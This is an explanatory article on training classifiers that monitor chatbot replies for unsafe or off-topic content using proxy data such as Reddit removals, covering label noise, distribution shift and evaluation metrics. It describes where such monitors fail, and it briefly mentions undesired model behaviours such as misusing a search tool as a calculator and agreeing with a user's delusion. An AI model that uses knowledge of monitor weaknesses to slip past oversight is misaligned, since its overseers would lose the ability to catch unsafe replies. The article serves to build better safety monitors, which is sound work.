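# Training classifiers for unsafe or off-topic AI outputs on proxy data: label noise, distribution shift and transfer

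## Source texts, source labels and the place of use

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage to a category, usually by scoring it and comparing the score with a threshold. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems use classifiers to flag replies that break the company's content policy (unsafe) or leave the task the company gave the system (off-topic). A classifier that flags such replies in a running system's conversations is called a monitor.

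Most developers cannot, at least at the start, collect thousands of their own system's replies and pay people to mark the bad ones, so they train their monitors on other data, such as social media posts, public safety datasets or examples written by a language model. For each classifier, the developer chooses a proxy corpus (training texts from somewhere other than the place of use), a label source (whatever assigns the training labels, such as human raters, platform metadata, another classifier or a language model) and a target medium (the stream of text on which the classifier will run). These choices are separate. A developer can keep the texts and replace the labels, or keep both and move the classifier to another product, and these two changes lead to different kinds of error.

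### Forum removals as labels for a chatbot

Reddit is a discussion site divided into forums, where volunteer moderators remove comments that break the forum's rules. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) built a dataset from these removals. Their program saved public comments as users posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, then retrieved the same comments from the site 24 hours later. If a moderator had removed a comment, the site returned a "removed" tag instead of the text, and the researchers recovered the original from their own log. They collected 4.6 million removed comments this way, then discarded about 1.05 million that were replies to other removed comments, because moderators had told them that removing a comment sometimes removes its replies too. After further cleaning, they kept 2.8 million comments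 from the 100 forums with the most removals. For each forum, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up.

The proxy corpus is Reddit comments, and the labels come from a record of what moderators did. Nobody read the comments in order to label them, and the researchers do not know why any particular comment was removed. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021), which also takes labels from Reddit moderators, warns that such labels can carry the moderators' biases.

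The other half of the data has a different problem. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, had crowd workers check comments that high-recall classifiers had picked out, and estimated that moderators removed only one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. "Still online" is therefore a poor stand-in for "acceptable", though less poor than it sounds. Violations made up about 6% of comments in 2016, so a random sample of comments that stayed up would be roughly 94% correctly labelled even with moderators missing nearly everything. (How much error of this sort a classifier can absorb, and of which kinds, is the question of label noise.)

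If a developer runs the classifier on a chatbot's replies, some of the training still applies. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert looked at comments that at least 85 of their 100 classifiers would remove and found eight widely shared norms, including rules against personal attacks, misogynistic slurs and racist or homophobic speech. A chatbot should not produce these either. Another of the eight norms, against abusing or criticising moderators, has no counterpart in a chatbot. A chatbot can also do harm in ways that a forum corpus may hardly contain, for example by calmly agreeing with a user's delusion. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert suggested that new communities borrow data from communities with similar values, but a forum differs far more from an AI system than two such communities differ from each other.

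### Why developers borrow

Unsafe replies and risky prompts are both rare. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade replies from OpenAI's ChatGPT in about 1.3 million conversations. One undesired behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which the model calls a search tool as if it were a calculator, occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. At that rate, a developer would have to label about 2.8 million randomly sampled replies to find 1,000 examples. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an illustrative rate at which a well-aligned model might answer a prompt unsafely. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022)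 found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

Markov and colleagues scored production traffic with their current classifier and had people label the texts that scored high or that the classifier was unsure about. This found up to 22 times more undesired examples, but a new system has neither the traffic nor the classifier that the method requires. They call this the cold start problem, and they addressed it partly by having the language model GPT-3 write examples from templates.

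Conversations are also private, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that AI laboratories usually cannot share them with outside researchers. The laboratory's own sample is incomplete too. Williams and colleagues used data only from users who allow it to be used for model improvement, and they excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments.

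Labelling costs money, and hard cases need experts. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental distress. They agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This matters when comparing borrowed labels with "proper" ones, because even specialists looking at actual replies disagreed this much.

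A developer who starts with borrowed data may do well to stop using it at some point. Markov and colleagues found public datasets useful for a noisy first version of a classifier, but they caution that academic data can make a classifier worse once enough well-labelled production data exist. Classifiers that they trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic. They attributed this to differences in the texts, which were much longer in the traffic and included prompts with worked examples, while the public texts were mostly short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. Because the traffic included users' prompts, the result does not measure performance on AI replies alone.

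### Distant supervision

Researchers were taking labels from sources created without reference to the text well before chatbots. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) wanted a program that could extract facts from sentences, such as who directed which film. Hand-labelled sentences were few, so they used Freebase, a public database of facts, to label sentences from Wikipedia. If a sentence mentioned two things that Freebase listed as related, they treated it as an example of that relation.

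The assumption fails often. Freebase lists Nantes as part of France, so the method takes a sentence about the Edict of Nantes helping the Protestants of France as an example of that relation, though the sentence only mentions both places. To reduce the effect of such errors, Mintz and colleagues combined the evidence from every sentence that mentioned the same pair. Their program extracted 10,000 facts, of which an estimated 67.6% were correct. For negative examples they drew random pairs that Freebase did not list as related, knowing that some were related but missing from the database. As with the comments that Reddit's moderators left up, some negatives were therefore mislabeled, but few enough to tolerate, because random pairs are rarely related.

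Also in 2009, Go, Bhayani and Huang at Stanford used emoticons as sentiment labels. They labelled tweets with a smiling face positive and tweets with a sad face negative, dropped those with both, and labelled some tweets by hand for testing. Boia, Faltings and colleagues later checked the idea with live users and found that an emoticon's sentiment agreed substantially with that of the whole tweet, but only slightly better than chance with that of the accompanying words. So a label can be right about the whole message and nearly useless for the part the classifier is supposed to learn from. Reddit removals have the same problem as labels when a moderator acted on the thread or the user's history but the classifier sees only one comment.

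Both of these projects used labels made for another purpose, but each trained and tested on the same kind of text. Mintz and colleagues used Wikipedia, and the emoticon classifier used tweets. A monitor for AI outputs that is trained on forum comments has to handle a change in the kind of text as well as labels made for another purpose.

### Three ways the data can change

Each text *x* has a correct label *y*. The joint distribution of *x* and *y* differs between the training data and the target medium, and statisticians classify such differences by which parts of the distribution stay fixed.

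In **covariate shift**, the distribution of texts, P(*x*), changes, but the right label for any given text does not, so P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. If a chatbot that used to answer cooking questions starts helping with computer code, its replies look different, but any particular reply is as safe or unsafe as it would have been before. How much this matters depends on how the texts have changed. Sheahan and Carroll took prompts from WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, had newer OpenAI models write fresh replies to them, and compared the rate of bad replies with the rate in production. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about eleven of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most tied to tool use, which is rare in the old chats, than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll estimated rates and did not train classifiers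 on WildChat, but a classifier trained on it would have few examples of tool use to learn from.

In **label shift**, the share of unsafe texts, P(*y*), changes, but the distribution of texts within each class, P(*x* | *y*), stays the same. It is also called prior probability shift or target shift (*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, 2023). Suppose an update halves the number of unsafe replies from a chatbot. If the remaining unsafe replies are a random half of the old ones, this is label shift, and a developer who knows the new share can correct the classifier's scores for it. If the update removed the blatant cases and left the subtle ones, P(*x* | *y*) has also changed and the correction fails.

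In **concept shift**, the right label for the same text changes, so P(*y* | *x*) changes. A reply that lists the dangerous doses of a common painkiller may be fine in a tool for pharmacists but a violation in a chatbot for teenagers. Policies also change over time and differ between companies. Sheahan and Carroll set aside OpenAI's own categories when they compared models from several laboratories, because each laboratory defines permitted content differently. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to changed data, describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between text and label changes in an unknown way.

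The first two definitions are popular partly because each holds one conditional distribution fixed, which makes the mathematics manageable, according to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022). Real transfers may not keep either distribution fixed. The move from Reddit to a chatbot changes the texts, the share of bad ones and the rules all at once. The developer also cannot simply inspect the data to find out which shift has occurred, since *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* states that, in its setting, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

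### Unsafe and off-topic

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content moderation as deciding whether a text is harmful "under a target policy". By this definition, "unsafe" has no meaning without a policy. But one policy can cover millions of conversations, and policies overlap a good deal, so a racist slur from a forum remains a useful example elsewhere.

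Whether a text is off-topic depends on the task the system was given. A recipe for lasagne is on topic for a cooking assistant and off topic for a bank's customer service bot, and the correct label can't be determined from the recipe alone. For a classifier that receives only the text, every new task is therefore a concept shift. The developer can train a separate classifier for each task or give the classifier the task description along with the text. The second approach requires training data that pair each text with a task.

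Unsafe labels also depend on context, though less than off-topic labels do. Markov and colleagues observe that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their policy but may be unobjectionable in fiction. An unsafe label reused without its context is still often right, but an off-topic label is worthless without its task.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

**Recall** is the share of unacceptable texts that the classifier flags. The **false positive rate** is the share of acceptable texts that it flags. **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are truly unacceptable. Recall and the false positive rate each concern one class only, so under pure label shift they do not move. Precision depends also on the **base rate**, the share of texts in the medium that are truly unsafe or off-topic. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

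precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and run it on 100,000 texts.

| Base rate | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 6.25% (Reddit in 2016, Park and colleagues) | 5,625 | 938 | 85.7% |
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.035% (calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues) | 32 | 1,000 | 3.1% |

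The classifier has the same recall (90%) and false positive rate (1%) in every row. Nearly every flag is right on the balanced set, but eleven out of twelve are wrong when one text in a thousand is unsafe. For half the flags to be right at that prevalence, with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. OpenAI similarly compares its own detection of unsafe conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

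When only one text in a thousand is unacceptable, accuracy is uninformative, because a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. Researchers therefore often report measures that cover all thresholds. **AUC** is the probability that a random unacceptable text scores above a random acceptable one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, whatever the base rate, which makes it comparable across datasets. It is also rather lenient, because it gives weight to thresholds with false positive rates of 10% or 30%, which are too high for live traffic. **AUPRC**, the area under the curve of precision against recall, depends on the base rate. Guessing scores about 0.5 on a balanced set and about 0.001 when one text in a thousand is unacceptable. An AUPRC of 0.5 can therefore be worthless or impressive, depending on the share of unacceptable texts in the test set, so readers need to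 know that share to interpret the score.

Measuring any of these figures for the target medium requires unacceptable texts from that medium, which the developer lacked in the first place. If one reply in a thousand is unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten unsafe replies, too few to distinguish a recall of 90% from one of 70%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers platform content rather than AI replies, reports wide daily error bars for rare policy areas and suggests pooling the data by week. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

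## What label noise a classifier can tolerate

Reddit's moderators missed most violating comments, but most of the comments they left up were acceptable. How much a classifier can learn from such labels depends mostly on which texts are mislabeled, and statisticians have three main models of how those errors are distributed.

### Careless raters, mixed piles and keyword filters

In **class-conditional noise**, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the text's true class. For example, a hurried rater might miss 30% of unsafe texts and flag 10% of safe ones, regardless of what else the texts contain. Let *u* be the share of unsafe texts labeled "safe" and *s* the share of safe texts labeled "unsafe".

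A developer can label comments without a rater by treating those from an abusive forum as "unsafe" and those from a well-run forum as "safe". In the **mutual contamination** model of such data, a share *a* of the "unsafe" set is really safe, and a share *b* of the "safe" set is really unsafe (from here on, *b* no longer means the base rate). The model applies only if the safe texts in the "unsafe" set resemble safe texts in general, and the unsafe texts in the "safe" set resemble unsafe texts in general. Two forums meet this condition only if they discuss similar things in similar ways. If one is about video games and the other about gardening, a classifier can tell the sets apart by subject without learning anything about abuse.

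Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, show that class-conditional noise is a special case of mutual contamination, so results about contaminated piles also apply when raters mislabel each class at a fixed rate. The same noise can have very different rates in the two descriptions. Suppose that, as on Reddit in 2016, 6% of comments break the rules and moderators remove 5% of those, and that they also remove one acceptable comment in a thousand (an invented figure). Then *u*, the share of rule-breaking comments left up, is 0.95, which looks too high to learn from. But *a*, the share of removed comments that are acceptable, is only about 0.24, and *b*, the share of remaining comments that break the rules, is about 0.06.

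A keyword filter's errors are more regular. It flags "this traffic is killing me" every time and never flags an insult that contains no listed word. This is **instance-dependent noise**, where the error rate varies from text to text. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021), however, treats learning from keywords and unlabelled documents as a case of mutual contamination. That is reasonable if the documents the keywords select are otherwise representative of their classes, but a classifier that reads the same words may learn only the keyword list.

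### Why the ranking survives

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on two contaminated piles. The measured AUC is the chance that a random text from the "unsafe" pile scores above a random text from the "safe" pile. Write *A* for the true AUC. Every such pair of texts falls into one of four cases:

| Text from the "unsafe" pile is really | Text from the "safe" pile is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
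|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | safe | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| unsafe | unsafe | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1/2 |
| safe | safe | *a*(1 − *b*) | 1/2 |
| safe | unsafe | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

In the second and third cases both texts come from the same true class, so either is equally likely to score higher (ties count as half). Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

measured AUC = (1 − *a* − *b*)*A* + (*a* + *b*)/2 = 1/2 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 1/2).

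With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.05 and a true AUC of 0.95, the measured AUC is 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.84. The factor 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.75, is the same for every classifier tested on these piles, so the one with the highest true AUC also has the highest measured AUC. The developer can therefore pick the best classifier without knowing *a* or *b*. The same algebra applies to users' prompts and an AI's replies.

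The condition is that *a* + *b* stays below 1. At exactly 1 the two piles are identical mixtures, so a classifier can't learn anything from them, and above 1 the order reverses. This is a weak requirement. If 70% of the abusive forum's comments are harmless and 2% of the well-run forum's are abusive, most of the "unsafe" pile is mislabelled, but the sum is only 0.72. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would have an AUC of about 0.63 when measured on these labels, and most developers would discard it.

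Noise of this kind increases the number of test texts needed to compare classifiers. Two classifiers with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93 would differ by less than 0.006 in measured AUC on the forum piles. Detecting that difference would take roughly thirteen times as many texts as on clean piles, because the number needed grows with 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)².

The formula also gives a maximum score of 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, which a perfect classifier would reach. In the first example, this is 0.875. If a classifier scores clearly higher, either the developer has the wrong values for *a* and *b*, or the label errors follow a pattern that the classifier has learned.

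### What does not survive

**Balanced error** is the average of the false positive rate *f* and the miss rate *m* (one minus recall). On contaminated piles, the measured miss rate is (1 − *a*)*m* + *a*(1 − *f*) and the measured false positive rate is (1 − *b*)*f* + *b*(1 − *m*). Averaging these gives

measured balanced error = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true balanced error + (*a* + *b*)/2.

So balanced error also ranks classifiers correctly. AUC behaves the same way because it is in effect an average of balanced errors over many thresholds. Menon and colleagues (2015) prove that balanced error is essentially the only measure built from the false positive and false negative rates that a developer can optimise on contaminated data without knowing anything about the contamination.

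The separate rates do change, and for a monitor this is the more serious problem. When tested on piles with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will appear to have 72% recall and a 5.5% false positive rate. A developer who wants no more than 1% false positives will then raise the threshold. But 5% of the "safe" pile is unsafe, and each of those texts counts as a false positive when the classifier correctly flags it, so the measured rate cannot fall to 1% until true recall is 20% or less. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016), which extends a 2013 paper by Scott, Blanchard and Handy, shows that a threshold set by the measured false positive rate is right only if the "safe" pile is clean (or the classifier is guessing). Since monitors need very low false positive rates, a developer with money to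 check only one pile should probably check that one.

Label noise also distorts probabilities. If a text has probability *p* of being unsafe, the probability that it is labeled unsafe is (1 − *u*)*p* + *s*(1 − *p*). This rises with *p*, so the texts keep their order. At the Reddit rates above, a comment that certainly breaks the rules has a 5% chance of removal, so on comments in their natural proportions, the most accurate prediction is that moderators will remove nothing.

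Accuracy is unreliable for the same reason. With the hurried rater's error rates (*u* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1), a text is more likely than not to be labelled "unsafe" only when *p* is above two thirds, so the classifier that best predicts the labels lets through texts that are 60% likely to be unsafe. If *u* and *s* are equal, the cut-off stays at one half. The two piles also contain no information about the base rate in the target medium, which the developer needs to calculate precision there.

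### From measuring to training

The results so far use the labels only to compare finished classifiers. Training is more sensitive to label noise because it uses a loss, a penalty computed from each text's score and label, and the choice of loss matters. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves that the results for AUC and balanced error carry over to training if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the penalties for a score under the two labels add up to the same number whatever the score.

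The logistic loss, a very common choice, does not meet this condition. Its penalty grows without limit as a classifier contradicts a label more confidently, so a mislabelled text that the classifier gets right can have a large, harmful effect on training. In their experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better than many well-known alternatives on corrupted labels. But a classifier trained with a symmetric loss can only be used to classify or rank texts, not to estimate how likely a text is to be unsafe.

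*An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes a worst case, from Long and Servedio, with three points in a plane that a straight line separates perfectly. If labels flip at random at any rate above zero, a linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss does no better than guessing. More flexible classifiers avoid this failure, given enough data. So does a simple one that compares a new text with the average safe text and the average unsafe text, because random flips at the same rate in both classes shrink the difference between the averages without changing its direction.

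### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows *u* and *s*, it is possible to undo the noise during training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace the loss with a mixture of the losses under both labels. Write L(unsafe) for the penalty that a text's score would get if its label were "unsafe", and L(safe) for the other. The corrected penalties are

- for a text labelled "unsafe": [(1 − *s*) L(unsafe) − *u* L(safe)] / (1 − *u* − *s*)
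- for a text labelled "safe": [(1 − *u*) L(safe) − *s* L(unsafe)] / (1 − *u* − *s*).

For the hurried rater, the two penalties are 1.5 L(unsafe) − 0.5 L(safe) and about 1.17 L(safe) − 0.17 L(unsafe). A truly unsafe text gets the first penalty 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. On average, the L(safe) terms cancel, leaving exactly L(unsafe), the penalty a correct label would have given. The same holds for safe texts. However, the correction is right only on average, and dividing by 1 − *u* − *s* magnifies chance fluctuations, so very noisy labels need far more data.

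Natarajan and colleagues' second method is simpler. It keeps the ordinary loss but gives a weight of (1 + *u* − *s*)/2 to texts labelled "unsafe" and (1 − *u* + *s*)/2 to texts labelled "safe", or 0.6 and 0.4 in this example. When a rater misses unsafe texts at a higher rate than they flag safe ones, the "unsafe" labels are more trustworthy, so they get more weight. On artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted, but they had flipped the labels themselves, at rates that depended only on the class.

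Both of these methods correct the penalty. Forward correction instead converts the classifier's predicted probabilities into predictions about the noisy labels and compares those with the labels in the training data. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* lists it as the main alternative when there are more than two classes.

*Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2020) derives the corresponding correction for contaminated piles and a rule for combining several pairs of piles. Each pair should get a weight proportional to its size times (1 − *a* − *b*)². Two forums with 100,000 comments each and *a* + *b* = 0.7 should therefore get about the same weight as two carefully checked piles of 10,000 each with *a* + *b* = 0.05. The rule assumes that unsafe texts look the same in every corpus, and that safe texts do too. Borrowed corpora often violate this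 assumption.

### Where the noise rates come from

The most direct way to estimate the rates is to have careful people relabel a random sample from each pile. The share of safe texts in the "unsafe" sample estimates *a*, and the share of unsafe texts in the "safe" sample estimates *b*. A few hundred texts per pile are enough for a usable estimate unless the share is tiny.

A developer can also estimate the noise rates *s* and *u* from the noisy data alone, assuming that some texts are certainly unsafe and some certainly safe. A certainly unsafe text gets the label "unsafe" with probability 1 − *u*, the highest possible, and a certainly safe one gets it with probability *s*, the lowest possible. The developer trains a classifier to predict the noisy labels and looks at its highest and lowest probabilities for "unsafe". If they are 0.7 and 0.1, then *u* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1.

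Blanchard and colleagues assume mutual irreducibility, which means that neither class's distribution can be a mixture that contains some of the other's. Without this assumption the problem has no unique solution, because a set of texts that looks mixed could be mislabelled or could contain ambiguous texts, and the data would be the same either way. They choose the explanation with the most label noise.

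This is a concern for unsafe text because a threat may be fine in fiction, so perhaps no short text is certainly unsafe. If the clearest cases are only 90% likely to be unsafe, the highest probability in the example falls from 0.7 to 0.64, and the developer concludes that the rater misses 36% of unsafe texts instead of 30%. The estimate also depends on the classifier's most extreme probabilities, which are often its least reliable.

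### Combining weak labellers

Developers often have several poor sources of labels but no good one. In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), users write labelling functions, short programs that each label some of the texts and abstain on the rest. One might look for slurs, another might use an old classifier, and a third might look up facts in a database, as in distant supervision. A statistical model estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, then combines the votes into a probability for each text. The final classifier is trained on these probabilities. In a 2014 contest on extracting facts from documents (not prompts or AI replies), a neural network trained this way scored almost six points higher than a comparable one on F1, which combines precision and recall.

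Agreement between labellers can reveal their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose three labellers vote on every text, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% in both classes, and their errors are independent given the true class. A labeller's edge is twice its accuracy minus one, so the edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any two labellers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. The developer can observe these three numbers and solve for the edges. The first labeller's edge is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which matches its 90% accuracy.

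If the third labeller is instead a copy of the second, as might happen if two keyword lists came from the same source, the products become 0.48, 0.48 and 1. The same calculation then gives the two copies an accuracy of 100% instead of 80%, and the best labeller 74% instead of 90%. This happens because the method infers accuracy from agreement, and the copies agree even when they are wrong. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that certain labelling functions depend on each other, which helps if the user knows about the dependence. Errors can also coincide for less visible reasons, for example when several classifiers were trained on the same biased dataset.

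### Errors that follow the text

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are in a particular dialect, and 10% of texts are unsafe both within the dialect and outside it. The labeller flags every unsafe text, but it also flags 30% of the harmless texts in the dialect. It makes no other mistakes. Only 270 labels are wrong, so *a* is about 0.21 and *b* is 0, which is almost the same amount of noise as in the first AUC example.

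A perfect classifier gives every unsafe text a high score and every safe text a low one. A second classifier gives the same high score to every unsafe text and to everything in the dialect.

| Classifier | True AUC | Measured AUC if the 270 errors fall on random safe texts | Measured AUC if they all fall on the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Treats the whole dialect as unsafe | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

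The perfect classifier scores higher than the prejudiced one when the errors are random, as the theory predicts. When the same number of errors is concentrated in one dialect, the prejudiced classifier scores much higher and also exceeds the ceiling of 0.89. More data from the same labeller would not change this result. Such errors could come from human raters unfamiliar with the dialect, or from a toxicity classifier or language model used as the labeller.

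Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the most accurate classifier on the noisy labels is also the most accurate on the true ones if two conditions hold. The error rate can vary from text to text, but it must not depend on the true class, and it must stay below one half for every text. This guarantee does not extend to balanced error, although it does under class-conditional noise.

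The other condition, which protects AUC, is that errors are most common on texts whose true label is most uncertain and become rarer as texts get more clearly safe or unsafe. The miss rate minus the false alarm rate must also not rise as texts become more clearly unsafe. Conscientious raters who struggle with borderline cases may come close to meeting this condition. Keyword filters do not, since they can miss a blatant insult and flag an obviously innocent joke.

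The dialect example breaks the condition for AUC, because the labeller makes its mistakes on plainly harmless texts. It still meets the condition for accuracy. A classifier that learns these labels well gives harmless dialect texts a score of 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.5 would let them through. But if a developer lowers the cut-off to 0.2 to catch more unsafe texts, the classifier will flag all of them. It would also flag them at 0.5 if the labeller had wrongly flagged 60% of them instead of 30%.

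Menon and colleagues (2016) tested the benign kind of noise on images of handwritten digits, adding more label errors near the boundary between two digits. With 16% of the labels flipped, an ordinary linear classifier told sixes from sevens with almost 99% accuracy. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while an algorithm suited to this noise reached 81%. Because the researchers chose where the errors went, the experiment shows that the theory works when its condition holds, but gives little evidence about whether real labellers' errors meet that condition.

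### The clean validation set

Researchers usually tune noise-tolerant training methods, and decide when to stop training, by checking performance on a validation set. In studies of weak supervision, that set has often had clean, human-made labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how much the methods' performance depended on this clean validation set. They ran several methods on standard language datasets with weak labels, including news articles and film reviews (again neither prompts nor AI replies).

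When the settings were chosen using weak labels instead of clean ones, the trained classifiers generally did no better than the weak labels. This fits the theory, because if the validation labels have the same errors as the training labels, accuracy on them favours a classifier that reproduces those errors.

They then used the clean validation examples for ordinary training. Training on these alone generally matched or beat the specialised methods, and most of the advantage of those methods disappeared even with five clean examples per class. Another simple option was to train on the weak labels first and then continue on the clean ones, which mostly removed the gap between the elaborate methods and plain training. A developer who reads that a method works "without labelled data" should therefore check how its authors chose the settings.

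Five examples per class are easy to collect for news topics, but finding five examples of a failure as rare as calculator hacking would mean reading about 14,000 randomly sampled replies. Searching with a rough classifier is faster, but it finds cases similar to those the classifier already detects, so a validation set built that way will leave out some of the same cases the classifier misses.

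## What must stay fixed when the data change

The results on label noise relate a classifier's performance on wrong labels to its performance on right ones, for the same kind of text. A monitor for AI replies also has to cope with a new kind of text. In the problem called unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has many labelled proxy texts and, once the system is running, many of its replies without labels. Every solution assumes that some property of the proxy corpus also holds in the target medium, and the methods differ mainly in which property they assume. The results below are mostly mathematical, and the few accompanying experiments used images or sentiment data, never users' prompts or AI replies.

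### Weighting the proxy texts

Under covariate shift the right label for each text stays the same, so a classifier's mistakes on the proxy corpus would also be mistakes in the target medium. They just occur in different proportions. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira (2000) introduced in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, corrects the proportions by giving each proxy text *x* the weight

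w(*x*) = P_target(*x*) / P_proxy(*x*).

Weighting each proxy text *x* by w(*x*) = P_target(*x*) / P_proxy(*x*) makes a text that is four times as common in the target medium as in the proxy corpus count four times. The weighted average over the proxy texts then estimates the average over the target medium.

Suppose a proxy corpus is 80% small talk and 20% help with computer code, while the target medium is 20% small talk and 80% code help. In both, a classifier gets 5% of the small talk and 25% of the code help wrong. Its error rate on the proxy corpus is 9%. Weighting each proxy example by its topic's share of the target divided by its share of the proxy corpus (0.25 for small talk, 4 for code help) gives an error rate of 21%, which is what the developer will see in use.

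The developer can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on code counts sixteen times as much as a mistake on small talk. This matters mainly for simple classifiers, which cannot fit both kinds of text and have to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. A classifier flexible enough to learn the right rule for both will do so without the weights, given enough data.

Nobody knows the probability of a text in either medium, so the developer must estimate the ratio. A common way is to train a second classifier to tell proxy texts from target texts, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a text probability *q* of coming from the target medium, the text's weight is *q*/(1 − *q*). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object to this method when the second classifier is a logistic regression, because no theory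 guarantees that the estimated weights are correct.

Whether covariate shift holds also depends on the classifier's input. The reply "Yes, you're right about that" is harmless if the user has added up a bill, but dangerous if the user believes the neighbours are poisoning him. If the system attracts more users with such delusions, this reply is more likely to be unsafe, even though the policy and the reply haven't changed. Giving the classifier the prompt along with the reply removes this particular problem.

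### Where the proxy corpus has no texts to weight

Weighting can make rare texts in the proxy corpus count for more, but it can't make up for missing ones. It therefore requires overlap, which Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) state in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* as the condition that every text that can occur in the target medium has at least some minimum probability in the proxy corpus. The proxy corpus can still contain any amount of material that never occurs in the target medium, such as forum comments that a chatbot would never write, because those texts get a weight of zero.

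Having little overlap between the proxy and target data makes the estimates unstable. As a rule of thumb, the effective sample size is about the number of weighted texts divided by their average squared weight. In the example above, 10,000 proxy texts have an effective sample size of about 3,100. If only 1% of the proxy corpus were code, each piece of code would have a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would be about 160.

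Forum comments and AI replies overlap very little. A typical comment is a sentence or two of casual prose, while an AI reply may be several hundred words long, with headings, numbered steps and code. A classifier trained to tell the two apart will be right nearly every time, so importance weighting based on its output gives nearly every comment a weight close to zero. Training then depends on the few comments that look like AI replies, such as a long set of instructions posted in a help forum. Very few of those will be unsafe examples, which matter most for training the monitor.

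Johansson and colleagues note that overlap becomes less likely as the number of features grows, because many features have nothing to do with the label but reveal where a text came from. An obvious response is to remove those features. If the classifier uses only which words occur, ignoring length and layout, the two media overlap far more.

The covariate shift assumption can hold for whole texts but fail for the features that remain. For example, a fair share of the forum comments that contain the word "kill" might be threats, while in a programming assistant's replies the word nearly always refers to stopping a process. Each complete text deserves the same label in either medium, but the probability that a text is unsafe *given that it contains "kill"* is quite different. The developer may therefore have to choose between features that overlap and features whose meaning is stable.

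### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Under label shift, only the shares of safe and unsafe texts change. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities on the training data, the correction is simple. Write π for the base rate, and convert each probability to odds (the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe"). Then

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

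A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If the classifier was trained on balanced data, the old base-rate odds are 1. If one text in a thousand is unsafe in the target medium, the new base-rate odds are 1/999. The corrected odds are then 9/999, so the probability that the text is unsafe is about 0.9%. A text would need an original score above 0.999 to be more likely unsafe than safe.

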